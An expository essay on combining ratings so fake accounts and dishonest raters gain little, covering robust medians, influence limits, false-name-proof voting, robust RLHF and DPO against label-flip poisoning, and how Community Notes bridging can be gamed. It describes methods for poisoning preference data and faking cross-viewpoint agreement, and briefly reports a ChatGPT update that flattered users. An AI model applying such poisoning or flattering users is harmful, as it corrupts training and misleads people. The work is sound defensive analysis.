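A rule's breakdown point is the share of dishonest inputs beyond which an attacker can move the result as far as they like. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single report of a million hours would raise it above 100,000. This trimmed mean has a breakdown point of 20%, so it worked with one fake among ten reports but failed with three among twelve.

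The median's breakdown point is 50%. As long as most reports are honest, the median can't be higher than the highest honest report or lower than the lowest. Eight fakes among 17 reports raised the median only to 12 hours, which a real owner had reported. No rule that takes its answer from the reports and treats them all alike can have a higher breakdown point. If half the reports give about 10 hours and half give 100, you can't tell from the numbers which half is honest.

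Fakes can still move a median before it breaks down. If 20% of the reports are fake and all of them are very high, the median lands on the honest reports' 62.5th percentile. At 40%, it lands on their 83rd. This does little harm when honest people nearly agree, as they do about the battery, but it can do a lot when they are divided. Suppose 52 people give a film five stars and 48 give it one. The median is five stars. Five fake one-star ratings bring it down to one star, although the mean falls only from 3.08 to 2.98. The fixed scale protects the mean by limiting how much each fake rating can change it.

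The median also needs an honest majority among the ratings of each item. An attacker with 1% of the accounts on a shopping site may still have written most of the ratings for a new product. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) searched registries on three blockchains, where AI agents rate one another, for reviewers whose accounts had a common source of money. It flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Chain and 90.6% on Base. According to *AgentValve* (2026), removing their feedback would leave 15.8%, 77.9% and 86.8% of the rated agents, respectively, with no feedback. Shared funding doesn't prove that one person controls the accounts, but if the flags are mostly right, the median for those agents would reflect the fake reviewers' ratings.

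### Limiting how far each account can move a score

*Robust Sparse Voting* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proposes scoring rules under which removing one account can't change any item's score by more than a chosen amount, L. A group of F fake accounts can therefore move a score by at most F × L, even if few or no honest people have rated the item. Neither the mean nor the median gives this guarantee.

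Their simplest rule is a regularised median. It chooses the result z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ w|x − z|,

where x is an account's score, w is the account's weight, and the sum runs over all accounts that scored the item. The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The term in front of it is a penalty for moving away from zero, which stands for a neutral score.

The formula works like a spring that pulls the result z towards zero with a force of z/L, which grows as the result moves away. Each account pulls the result towards its own score with a constant force equal to its weight w, whether that score is −1 or −1,000. The result settles where the forces balance. A new account adds a force of at most w, so it can move the result by at most Lw.

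Suppose L is 0.1, every account has a weight of 1, and one honest person gives an item a score of +1. The forces balance when z/0.1 = 1, so the result, z, is 0.1. If five fake accounts then each give the item −1, the net force from the accounts is 1 − 5 = −4, and the result falls to −0.4. The median would have fallen from +1 to −1. The table also covers larger groups.

| Honest scores of +1 | Fake scores of −1 | Median | Regularised median |
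|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.1 |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | −0.4 |
| 10 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 10 | 5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| 10 | 20 | −1 | −1 |

This protection also pulls the result towards the neutral value. One honest person's +1 counts as only 0.1, and ten people must agree before the result reaches +1. An excellent product with two reviews would look mediocre. A smaller L gives more protection but requires more honest raters. With ten honest people and five fakes, the regularised median does worse than the median, because the fakes lower its score to 0.5 and the median would ignore them.

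Allouah and colleagues describe another rule that avoids this drawback when many people rate an item. It moves extreme scores to the nearest edge of a window around the regularised median, then takes the mean. The window widens as more people rate the item. If all scores lie between −1 and +1 and L is 0.1, the rule gives exactly the ordinary mean once 80 people have rated. One more score could then move the mean by only about 0.025, so the mean no longer needs protection.

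Scores are also harder to combine when people use the scale differently, since one person's 6 may mean the same as another's 9. A system can put everyone on a common scale by comparing scores for items that several people have rated, but fake accounts can distort those comparisons, so Allouah and colleagues limit each account's influence on this step as well.

The complete method was tested on simulated data with 150 voters and 300 items. Honest voters each scored about 8% of the items, while malicious voters gave the same random scores to every item. At those rates, 150 honest voters would give an average item only about 12 scores, so 13 malicious accounts would outnumber the honest voters on that item. Setting L to 0.1 slightly reduced accuracy when nobody was malicious, but made the method much more tolerant of malicious voters than it was with no limit. When honest scores were very sparse,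 a simpler median did better, probably because too few people had rated the same items to establish a common scale.

A version of this method has run since September 2023 on Tournesol, a website where volunteers compare YouTube videos and choose which deserve a wider audience. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of more than 35,000 videos. That is about 11 comparisons per video, and one person may have made several of them, so Tournesol does face the problem of few honest scores.

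Tournesol sets L at 0.1. It uses a 20% quantile instead of the median. This favours videos that most users like over those that half love and half hate. Users mostly choose to rate good videos, so a typical rated video is better than a typical unrated one. Tournesol therefore assumes that 15% of rated videos are worse than a random YouTube video and sets the neutral score, zero, at that point.

On Tournesol, an account's weight depends on how much the site trusts it, based on its email domain and on other users who vouch for it. Accounts with little trust also receive some weight so that newcomers have a say, but the total extra weight on any video can't exceed 2 plus 10% of the trusted weight. If no trusted user has rated a video, ten thousand fake accounts would share a weight of 2. Together they could move the video's combined score at most 0.2 from neutral, or about 20 points on the displayed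 scale from −100 to 100.

This cap limits the fakes' combined weight, which a limit on each account can't do. But the fakes can still crowd out honest newcomers. A newcomer who rated such a video alone would have a weight of 1, but among a thousand fakes that weight would fall to about 0.002.

Hoang and colleagues tested resistance to attack only in simulations. A small L worked better when many users were untrustworthy, while a larger one was more accurate when most were honest. They don't report testing an attack on Tournesol's real data, so the site's use of the method shows that it can run at this scale but not how well it resists an attack.

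### Influence earned by useful ratings

An account can also earn its influence by making accurate contributions. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe an "influence limiter" for systems that predict how much a person will like something:

1. Ratings arrive one at a time, and the system records how much each one changes its prediction for a particular user.
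2. If that user later rates the item, the system checks whether each change brought the prediction closer to the user's opinion or took it further away.
3. Useful changes add to an account's credit and harmful ones reduce it. Every account also starts with a small allowance, c/n.
4. The system scales down the account's next rating so that the harm it could do never exceeds the account's credit.

No account can do more than c/n in net damage, so n fake accounts can do at most c in total. If c is 1 and the system must withstand 1,000 fake accounts, each account starts with an allowance of 0.001. This guarantee doesn't require an honest majority.

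The limiter gives accounts little credit for joining a consensus. If the prediction for a film is already high, another favourable rating barely changes it and earns almost nothing, even if the user loves the film. Accounts earn credit by rating a film accurately before the prediction becomes accurate. This resembles Goldman's point that a guru's blind follower adds no evidence once the guru has spoken.

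Attackers can earn credit with honest ratings and then use it to promote a lie. Their earlier ratings improved other predictions by about as much as the lie worsens one, so the total error stays within the limit. But errors of the same size count equally toward that total, even if some do more harm. If one system covered both films and supplements, a supplement company could earn credit by rating popular films accurately and use it to promote a dangerous pill.

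Resnick and Sami also count only the immediate damage from a false rating. Such a rating can also mislead the system when it interprets later ratings, but they leave protection against this to future work. The method also depends on learning what the user eventually thought of the item. A film site often gets this feedback, but a chatbot that recommends a knife may never get any.

The main drawback is that honest newcomers' ratings count for little until they have built up credit. The useful information that the limiter discards from each newcomer grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of n/c. To see why a logarithm might appear, suppose each useful rating doubles an account's credit. Going from 0.001 to 1 then takes about ten ratings and going from 0.000001 to 1 takes about twenty, so preparing for a thousand times as many fakes would only double the wait.

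Resnick and Sami proved that every system with this kind of protection must discard information at about that rate in the worst case. A well-informed newcomer and a lucky guesser look alike until they have rated many items, so a system that limits the guesser's influence must also limit the newcomer's. The loss grows without limit as the number of possible fakes does, and a recommender that could withstand any number of fakes would have to discard everything honest raters told it.

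A reputation system can make separate predictions for each person instead of giving everyone the same average. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol that limits the harm each malicious user does to honest ones. Its guarantee holds for every honest group at once, even when the groups have incompatible tastes. For example, people who love horror films and people who hate them could both receive good recommendations, while a single average would serve at least one group badly.

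Most of these guarantees are mathematical, and tests on real data are rare. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports one that uses simulated attackers but real records of 66 million payments made by AI agents over 157 days. Its method rates a service for a particular buyer by following payments outward from the parties that buyer already trusts. Fake accounts that only pay each other gain no influence, because no path of payments leads to them from those trusted parties.

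Ramji and colleagues compared the new ratings with collaborative filtering, the standard method of recommending what similar users chose. An earlier study, *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering*, had shown that common versions of this method are very easy to manipulate. A fake account can become "similar" to a target just by copying the target's known choices. In the simulations by Ramji and colleagues, manipulating the new ratings was about 23 times harder and cost 20% of everything the 813 buyers in the test had spent. But the payments in the data averaged only about nine cents, so the absolute cost of an attack could still be small.

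### Sharing weight among similar posts

A news feed or a chatbot that reads comments often has only the posts, with no scores to combine and no record of who was right before. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) proposes making similar posts share their weight, so that an actor gains little by posting many versions of one message.

The method needs some measure of the distance between two posts, such as how much their meanings differ. In its simplest version, it works as follows:

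1. Choose a threshold and link every pair of posts whose distance is no greater than it.
2. Put posts that are linked to each other and to exactly the same other posts into one class.
3. Give every class an equal share of the total weight, and divide each share equally among the posts in the class.
4. Repeat this for all thresholds up to a chosen maximum, and average the results.

Averaging over thresholds avoids a single cutoff between copies and originals, which an attacker could aim for. Suppose a feed has three unrelated posts and a campaign post with 20 close variants. If every post counted equally, the campaign would have 21/24 of the weight, or 87.5%. Now suppose the variants count as separate posts at the lowest 10% of thresholds and as one post with the original at the rest. The campaign then gets 87.5% of the weight at those lowest thresholds and 25% at the rest, or about 31% on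 average. With 2,000 variants, the average would rise only to about 32%.

Berriaud and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind, which depends on how far apart the variants are, not on how many there are. An attacker can get around it by writing posts that differ more. The researchers hope that such posts will also reinforce one another less. But language models can easily invent a separate story for each persona, and readers may find twenty different stories more convincing than twenty paraphrases.

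Berriaud and colleagues tested weight-sharing on an invented feed of 26 posts, each represented as a point on a plane. Six of the posts stood for independent users who agreed with one another. An attacker then added 20 variants of another post. Weight-sharing cut the campaign's share from almost half the feed to about that of a few independent posts, but the six honest users also lost weight. The researchers acknowledge that this is unavoidable when the distance measure can't distinguish genuine agreement from coordinated agreement. They haven't yet tested the method on real posts.

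This penalty can be severe. Suppose 90 residents write "please close this road to traffic" in much the same words, while ten others each give a different objection. If the threshold puts the 90 in one class and each objection in its own, the supporters receive one-eleventh of the weight, or 9%. That might be reasonable for a feed meant to show a range of arguments, where repeating the same request adds little, but it would be a very bad way to estimate how many residents want the road closed.

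Weight-sharing also discards evidence when separate witnesses happen to use the same words. Bara showed that similar reports need not have a common source.

Attackers could use weight-sharing against an honest post. By posting 99 weak versions of a strong argument, they could reduce the original to about a hundredth of the group's shared weight. They couldn't remove it completely, because the rule gives every post some weight, but a separate system would then have to pick the best version.

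### When extra accounts are free

Every rule described so far relies on a limit on the attacker, such as an honest majority, a known number of fakes, accounts that differ in trust, or posts that resemble each other. Without one, counting can't be safe. Suppose a rule follows 1,000 honest people when they all recommend a product. If one actor opens 1,000 accounts and submits the same recommendations, the rule gets the same input and must give the same result. A cap on each account's weight doesn't help, because the actor can open more accounts. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes such a cap for knowledge bases written by AI agents, concedes that enough fake accounts could outweigh its established members.

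In research on voting, a rule is called false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by voting under additional names. Majority rule is not false-name-proof, because a person on the losing side can always add votes until that side wins. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, point out that someone with enough accounts can set a product's mean or median rating to almost anything.

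For a choice between two options, the best false-name-proof rule selects an option if every vote supports it and otherwise flips a coin. If 100 people vote for A and one votes for B, A has only a 50% chance of winning.

No fair rule that removes the incentive to add fake votes can give A more than a 50% chance, even at 100 votes to one. With one vote on each side, a rule that treats the options alike must give each a 50% chance. If A's chance were higher at 100 votes to one, A's only supporter in the tied election would gain by adding 99 fake votes. Because those votes would look the same as real ones, a rule that prevents this gain also prevents 99 more real supporters from improving A's chance.

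*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer, 2007) describes every voting rule that treats all options alike and never gives people a reason to vote more than once or stay at home. With some fixed probability, such a rule ignores the votes and picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or flips a coin if the voters disagree. With three or more options, even a unanimous favourite can lose, because it might not be one of the two drawn.

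The result changes if each extra vote costs something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let c be the cost of an extra vote as a share of what a voter gains if the preferred option wins. When both options have at least one vote, their best rule gives the leading option a winning probability of

1/2 + c × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. If c is 0.15, a lead of five votes to three gives an 80% chance. An extra vote never raises the chance by more than c, so it is never worth buying. Leads tend to grow with the number of voters, so in large elections this rule almost always selects the option that the majority really prefers.

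In practice, c may be tiny because it depends on the stakes as well as the price of an account. If a business would gain $100,000 from winning and each account costs $9.99, the price Vijeh found for a Reddit comment, c is about 0.0001, and an option would need a lead of 5,000 votes to be certain of winning. For a product with a few hundred reviews, the result would be almost a coin toss.

The protection also weakens when people share the cost. If ten companies would all benefit from one fake vote, each pays only a tenth of its price. Wagman and Conitzer worked out the best rule against such groups and found that it doesn't reliably follow the majority, however many people vote. If c is 0.1 and between one-third and two-thirds of voters support each option, the rule picks the less popular option at least 40% of the time in very large elections.

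## Can ratings be combined so that dishonest raters gain little?

Most raters in RLHF compare answers instead of scoring them, so the developer has no list of scores from which to take a median. The developer trains a reward model to infer scores from these comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. In that model, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Training gives each answer a single score and ignores who made which choice.

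### What pooling rewards

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rating but isn't included in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly, the pooled scores rank answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives, so it doesn't reflect how much people care about their preferences.

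That can harm a minority even if everyone is honest. In one of the paper's examples, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on ratings from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These wealthier customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Poorer students badly need the information, but each of their choices counts the same as anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less.

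A Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose four raters each compare every pair of three answers. Two rank the answers A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. A and B each win six of their eight comparisons, so they get equal scores. Now one of B's supporters falsely claims to prefer C to A. A drops to five wins while B still has six, and the best-fitting scores put B ahead by about 0.42. The reward model then predicts that 60% of raters would choose B over A, although the raters are still evenly split between them.

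Lies like this can overturn a majority. If four of seven raters rank the answers A, B, C and three rank them B, A, C, then A has eleven wins to B's ten. If two of B's supporters falsely rank A last, A drops to nine wins and B comes first with ten.

In practice, a rater sees only some of the pairs and may not know which answer is the main rival. But someone promoting a brand doesn't need to know, because they can vote against every answer that praises a competitor.

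Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that the reward model should estimate a range of scores for each answer, so that disagreement among raters is visible. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One of the new models, which scored each answer by the low end of its range, reduced this to 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. However, a wide range doesn't show whether the dissenters are honest, and the range could be narrow if fake raters supplied nearly all the ratings.

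### Making lies less profitable

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who lie to get an AI system they like better. The paper describes each answer by a list of features and each rater by the weight they place on each feature. An answer's value to a rater is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the rater's weight for that feature.

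In one of their examples, two raters care about different features, which we can call brevity and warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and zero on warmth. A system that adds up the two raters' values picks A, which totals 1 to B's 3/4. If the rater who likes brevity pretends to dislike warmth by giving it a weight of −1, A's total falls to 1/2 and the system picks B. The lying rater's benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other rater's falls from 1/2 to zero.

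A single liar can do far more damage in the worst case. Suppose all the other raters want the same answer, but only mildly. The liar claims the strongest preference the system accepts for a feature that nobody really cares about. The system then picks an answer with this feature that benefits the liar slightly, and the group loses nearly everything it could have gained.

Under a strategyproof rule, no rater could gain by misreporting a preference. But Kleine Buening and colleagues show that such rules can produce very poor results. Their argument relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says that any strategyproof voting rule that can select at least three outcomes and doesn't use chance must always follow one particular voter. A strategyproof rule that uses chance can only be a mixture of such dictatorships and rules that choose between two fixed options.

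Suppose each of 100 raters has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that rater and almost nothing to the others. They all share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice would give the group a total of 99, but choosing any one rater's favourite would give it only about 1. In general, with k raters, a strategyproof method can't guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore accept a small incentive to lie and make further assumptions. Their method, the "pessimistic median", has five steps:

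1. Estimate each rater's weights separately, using only that rater's choices.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate. The margin is wider if the rater has made fewer choices.
3. Take the median weight for each feature across all raters. Because of the margins of error, this gives a set of possible medians.
4. Judge each way the AI system could behave by the least favourable medians in that set.
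5. Choose the behaviour that does best on this cautious test.

Taking the median instead of the average removes the benefit of exaggerating. Suppose five raters give warmth weights of −1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. If the first rater claims −10 instead, the average falls from 0.12 to −1.68, but the median stays at 0.3. That rater can move the median only by claiming a weight above 0.3, which would raise it when the rater wants it lower.

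Lying would never help a rater if the system knew the reported weights exactly, but errors in estimating them from real data may let a lie help a little. The limit on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of choices per rater, so four times as many choices would halve it.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The developer must know the relevant features and which choices came from which rater, and each rater must have compared a wide enough variety of answers. The system must also be able to adjust every feature independently of the others, which is doubtful for features such as brevity and detail. Without this last assumption, the proof that raters don't benefit from lying no longer holds.

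Adding raters can also weaken the quality guarantee, because one part of the possible loss grows in proportion to their number. To keep that part constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater must make four times as many choices.

The paper also says that the method approaches the best possible result as the numbers of raters and choices increase, but this isn't true for every group. The proof assumes that the median weight is close to the average in a large group, which is reasonable if opinions are spread symmetrically. If 80% of students give information about grants a weight of −0.1 and 20% give it a weight of 1, the average is 0.12, but the median is −0.1 however many students take part. Using the median would leave the grants out, as the pooled reward model did.

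Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study how to combine people's preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them. One of their strategyproof rules holds a vote on each choice the AI system will face, counting which option each person prefers but not how strongly. Another follows the preferences of one person picked at random, and a single model can reproduce this rule's average effect.

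Strategyproof rules limit what a rater can gain by lying, but they don't stop anyone from opening extra accounts. How much those accounts help depends on the rule. If one account is picked at random to decide the outcome, an actor with 30% of the accounts has a 30% chance of deciding it, and an actor with 60% has a 60% chance. Under majority vote, an actor with 30% loses unless enough honest people agree, while an actor with 60% wins every time.

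*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) offers weaker protection, which limits but doesn't eliminate what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A developer could also train a rule to resist lies by searching for profitable ones and penalising the rule whenever the search finds one. But *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) explains that in auctions such searches can miss the most profitable lies, so a rule may seem safe in training and then fail when raters find better lies.

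### Planning for wrong labels

A developer can also ignore raters' motives and assume that a certain share of the labels, which record the answer each rater preferred, is wrong. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) divides existing methods into those that assume a particular, possibly unrealistic kind of error and those that prepare for the worst case and tend to be too cautious. Many of these methods modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the AI system on raters' choices without a separate reward model.

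Random errors are the easiest to correct. If 70% of raters prefer A but 30% of the labels flip at random, A's recorded share is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. Someone who knows the flip rate can recover the original share:

(0.58 − 0.3) / (1 − 2 × 0.3) = 0.7.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the same idea to the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. For a flip rate ε below one-half, their corrected loss for each label is

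[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε).

On average, this equals the loss on clean labels. But reaching a given accuracy when the flip rate is ε takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, which is about six times as much at 30% and 25 times as much at 40%.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews from data with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The reviews scored 0.99 on average, the same as with clean labels, compared with 0.88 for ordinary DPO.

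In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) don't assume that errors are random. Their method gives each label its own correction, which stays at zero unless the label strongly contradicts the reward model's current scores. They prove that the scores approach the true ones as data accumulate, provided the number of bad labels grows more slowly than the dataset. This condition would hold if bad labels went from 100 among 10,000 to 1,000 among a million, but not if they stayed at 1%. The method beat standard training on three simulated robots, and beat ordinary DPO at dialogue and summarisation when the researchers flipped labels at random.

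*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes a stronger opponent, who can inspect all the data and change any share ε of it. Its method fits a reward model, sets aside the share ε of comparisons that fit the model worst, refits it to the rest, and repeats. If the data cover the possible situations well, the guaranteed limit on lost quality grows roughly in proportion to ε. Under a weaker condition on coverage, the best of the paper's limits grows with √ε, so halving that limit would require cutting the corrupted share to a quarter. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to systems in which several agents learn together.

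Such a guarantee applies to the system's overall performance, so it may not protect a subject with few labels. If most of the labels about one brand were planted, the honest ones might fit the model worst, and the method would set them aside.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, compared several defences on 160,000 preferences from Reddit, using models with only 384 parameters. They flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, on the pairs whose answers differed most, and to push the model towards a chosen result. The table shows how far each model's behaviour was from that of a model trained with ordinary DPO on clean labels, where zero means no difference.

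| Method | Clean labels | Random flips | Flips on the most different pairs | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Correction for random flips | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Removing the most different pairs | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Removing those pairs and penalising large changes to the model | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO, a worst-case method | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

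The correction by Ray Chowdhury and colleagues did best against random flips, but against targeted ones it was almost four times worse than no defence. Removing the most different pairs worked well only when the attacker had flipped exactly those pairs. WDPO barely changed with flipped labels, but its model was nearly as far from the reference when all the labels were clean as it was under attack. The defences that remove pairs also need an estimate of how many labels are wrong. When Yang and colleagues removed 30% of the pairs from clean data, the difference rose from zero to 0.018.

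The correction can backfire when raters coordinate. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer A, and a coordinated group changes 30 of those votes to B. A's share falls to 40%. Correcting for a random flip rate of 30% then gives (0.4 − 0.3)/0.4, or 25%, which is further from the true 70%. Unlike random flips at this rate, a coordinated group can put a different answer ahead, and the correction then exaggerates that answer's lead.

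Yang and colleagues describe the 30% rate as a severe stress test, not an estimate of real attacks. Their targeted attacker could also choose among all 160,000 labels, which a group of ordinary raters couldn't do.

### Checking raters against one another

Developers can also try to find out which raters are reliable. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating raters' accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. A simple version works like this:

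1. Treat the majority's answer to each question as correct for now.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they gave that answer.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

This method is good at finding careless raters, whose answers match the others' only by chance. But it assumes that raters' errors are independent, so a colluding majority can defeat it. Suppose ten raters answer yes-or-no questions. Four are honest and right 80% of the time, while the other six always agree on the wrong answer. The method estimates that the six are always right and that the honest raters are right only 20% of the time, so it counts an honest "yes" as evidence for "no".

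Six liars and four good raters would explain the ratings as well as six perfect raters and four who are usually wrong. The method picks the wrong explanation because it starts by assuming the majority is right. Raters who all copy one chatbot can also seem more reliable than they are, because they agree so often.

The developer can tell honest raters from colluders by mixing in questions with known answers. On 20 such questions, the honest raters will get about 16 right and the colluders none. But colluders who lie only about one brand are much harder to catch. If that brand comes up in 2% of questions, 20 randomly chosen test questions have only a one-in-three chance of including it. Even if they do, a single wrong answer wouldn't stand out, since the honest raters typically get four wrong. The test questions therefore need to cover the subjects that someone would want to manipulate.

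*Users as Annotators* (2025) uses performance differences between models to filter and weight ratings from unvetted users. This resembles a known-answer test, because a user who prefers a much weaker model's answers as often as a stronger one's is probably not reading carefully. Someone who lied about only one brand could pass this test too.

Peer prediction instead pays raters according to how their answers compare with other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that such payments can encourage truthful answers even when nobody can check them. In one version, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn more if their answer is more common than people predicted. Honest answers tend to do well because people who hold an opinion usually expect it to be more common than others do. But a group can agree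 in advance on a false answer and make it more common than predicted. A company that profits from the false answer can also afford to lose the payment.

A small set of trusted ratings protects better against a colluding majority. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016), Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar prove that an organiser who personally judges a few items from a large collection can find most of the good ones, with few bad ones among them, even if most raters are dishonest and work together. The number of items the organiser must judge doesn't grow with the number of raters.

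A few trusted ratings can be enough. If at least 10% of raters are reliable, the organiser has only a few competing sets of opinions to choose from, because the raters can't form more than ten separate groups of that size. In the example with ten raters, a few trusted answers would show that the four honest raters were right more often than the six colluders.

This works if reliable raters broadly agree with the organiser about what is good. On matters of taste, using the developer's own ratings as the trusted set would favour people who share the developer's taste. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether the ratings express real preferences before asking how to combine them.

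### What OpenAI has disclosed

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues report that the raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The reward model pooled their choices with the standard formula. In May 2025, after withdrawing an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI said that the update's training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Neither account describes a defence against raters who coordinate.

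## Should support from people who usually disagree count for more?

A company that records each rater's choices can see who tends to agree with whom. Bridging uses that record to give more weight to support from people who usually disagree with each other. Unlike rules that limit each account's influence, bridging depends on who gives the support.

The best-studied example is Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first a note needed 84% of its ratings to be helpful, so a group could get a note approved by bringing enough votes. In March 2022, the company began to require helpful ratings from people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization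 in Content Moderation*). Meta describes a similar rule for its own platforms in *Community Notes*.

### How the score works

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced the method, which models each rating like this:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. Each part of the formula absorbs a different reason for a high rating:

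- The overall mean absorbs raters' general tendency to call notes helpful.
- The rater term absorbs how generous or harsh a particular person is.
- The two viewpoints are positions on a line, with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, so it absorbs praise that comes from a shared outlook.
- The note term absorbs what is left, and X uses it as the note's score.

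Nobody tells the system anyone's politics. It adjusts all these numbers until the predictions fit the actual ratings, which places people who rate notes alike close together. The fitting also penalises large numbers, and penalises the note term five times as heavily as the viewpoints. A note therefore scores as helpful only when viewpoints can't explain the praise. X displays a note if its score reaches 0.40 and its viewpoint is less than 0.5 from the middle, although the live system adds further checks.

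Suppose each rater has a viewpoint of +1 or −1, and the overall mean and the rater term are both 0.17, roughly their averages in X's data.

| Note | Helpful ratings from the + side | Helpful ratings from the − side | Share helpful | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 of 180 | 0 of 20 | 90% | 0.16 |
| B | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 90% | 0.56 |
| C | 200 of 200 | No ratings | 100% | 0.11 |

Note A has twice as many supporters as note B, but only B reaches 0.40. If we ignore the penalties, the score of A or B is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, minus 0.34 for the mean and the rater term. A's midpoint is 0.5, and another thousand supporters from the + side would not change it. We can't tell from note C's ratings whether people liked the note or only its viewpoint, so the penalties determine how the credit is split, with five-sixths going to the viewpoint.

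Wojcik and colleagues tested the method by showing Twitter users misleading posts with and without notes. Notes chosen by bridging made people 41% less likely to agree with a post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The researchers had used that survey to pick the winning method, which tends to exaggerate the winner's effect. In a later survey, which didn't include the 84% rule, the reduction from bridging was 26%.

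### What an opponent's approval is worth

Bridging makes sense as a way of weighing evidence because people on the same side tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose partisans approve 90% of the accurate notes that suit their side and 80% of the inaccurate ones. Each approval then multiplies the odds that a note is accurate by only 1.125, and ten independent approvals multiply them by about 3.2. If opponents approve 50% of the accurate notes that embarrass them and 10% of the inaccurate ones, one opponent's approval multiplies the odds by 5.

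An opponent's rejection can be much weaker evidence than an opponent's approval. Suppose opponents are so hostile that they approve only 5% of accurate notes and 1% of inaccurate ones. An approval multiplies the odds that a note is accurate by 5, but a rejection multiplies them by 0.96, which is almost no evidence against the note. Bridging would still keep the note hidden. A system would be mistaken to read "not displayed" as "probably false", because the formula doesn't imply that.

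### Faking agreement between opponents

Bridging takes influence away from large one-sided crowds and gives it to anyone who seems to belong to the missing side. If 25 fake accounts with a viewpoint of −1 rated note A helpful, its score would rise from 0.16 to 0.44, which is high enough for the note to be displayed. Under a simple count, the same 25 accounts would raise the note's share of helpful ratings only from 90% to 91%.

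An account's viewpoint depends entirely on how it has rated other notes, so an actor can manufacture one. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) tested this threat in a simulation. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at X. In the simulation, 100 accounts first built up differing rating records, and the system placed them at viewpoints from about −0.4 to 0.4. Such accounts can then all praise one note, and the formula counts their praise as agreement between opponents.

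The researchers calculated how many added ratings would lift recent notes over the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for up to 10.7% of notes that scored below the median. That figure assumes the accounts could take any viewpoint from −1 to 1, a range that real raters occupy but the simulated accounts didn't reach. Within the range they did reach, the figure was 7.0%. Notes close to the threshold were much easier to lift, and 27.2% of all notes below the threshold needed fewer than ten ratings. No note that scored below −0.05 could be lifted with fewer than ten.

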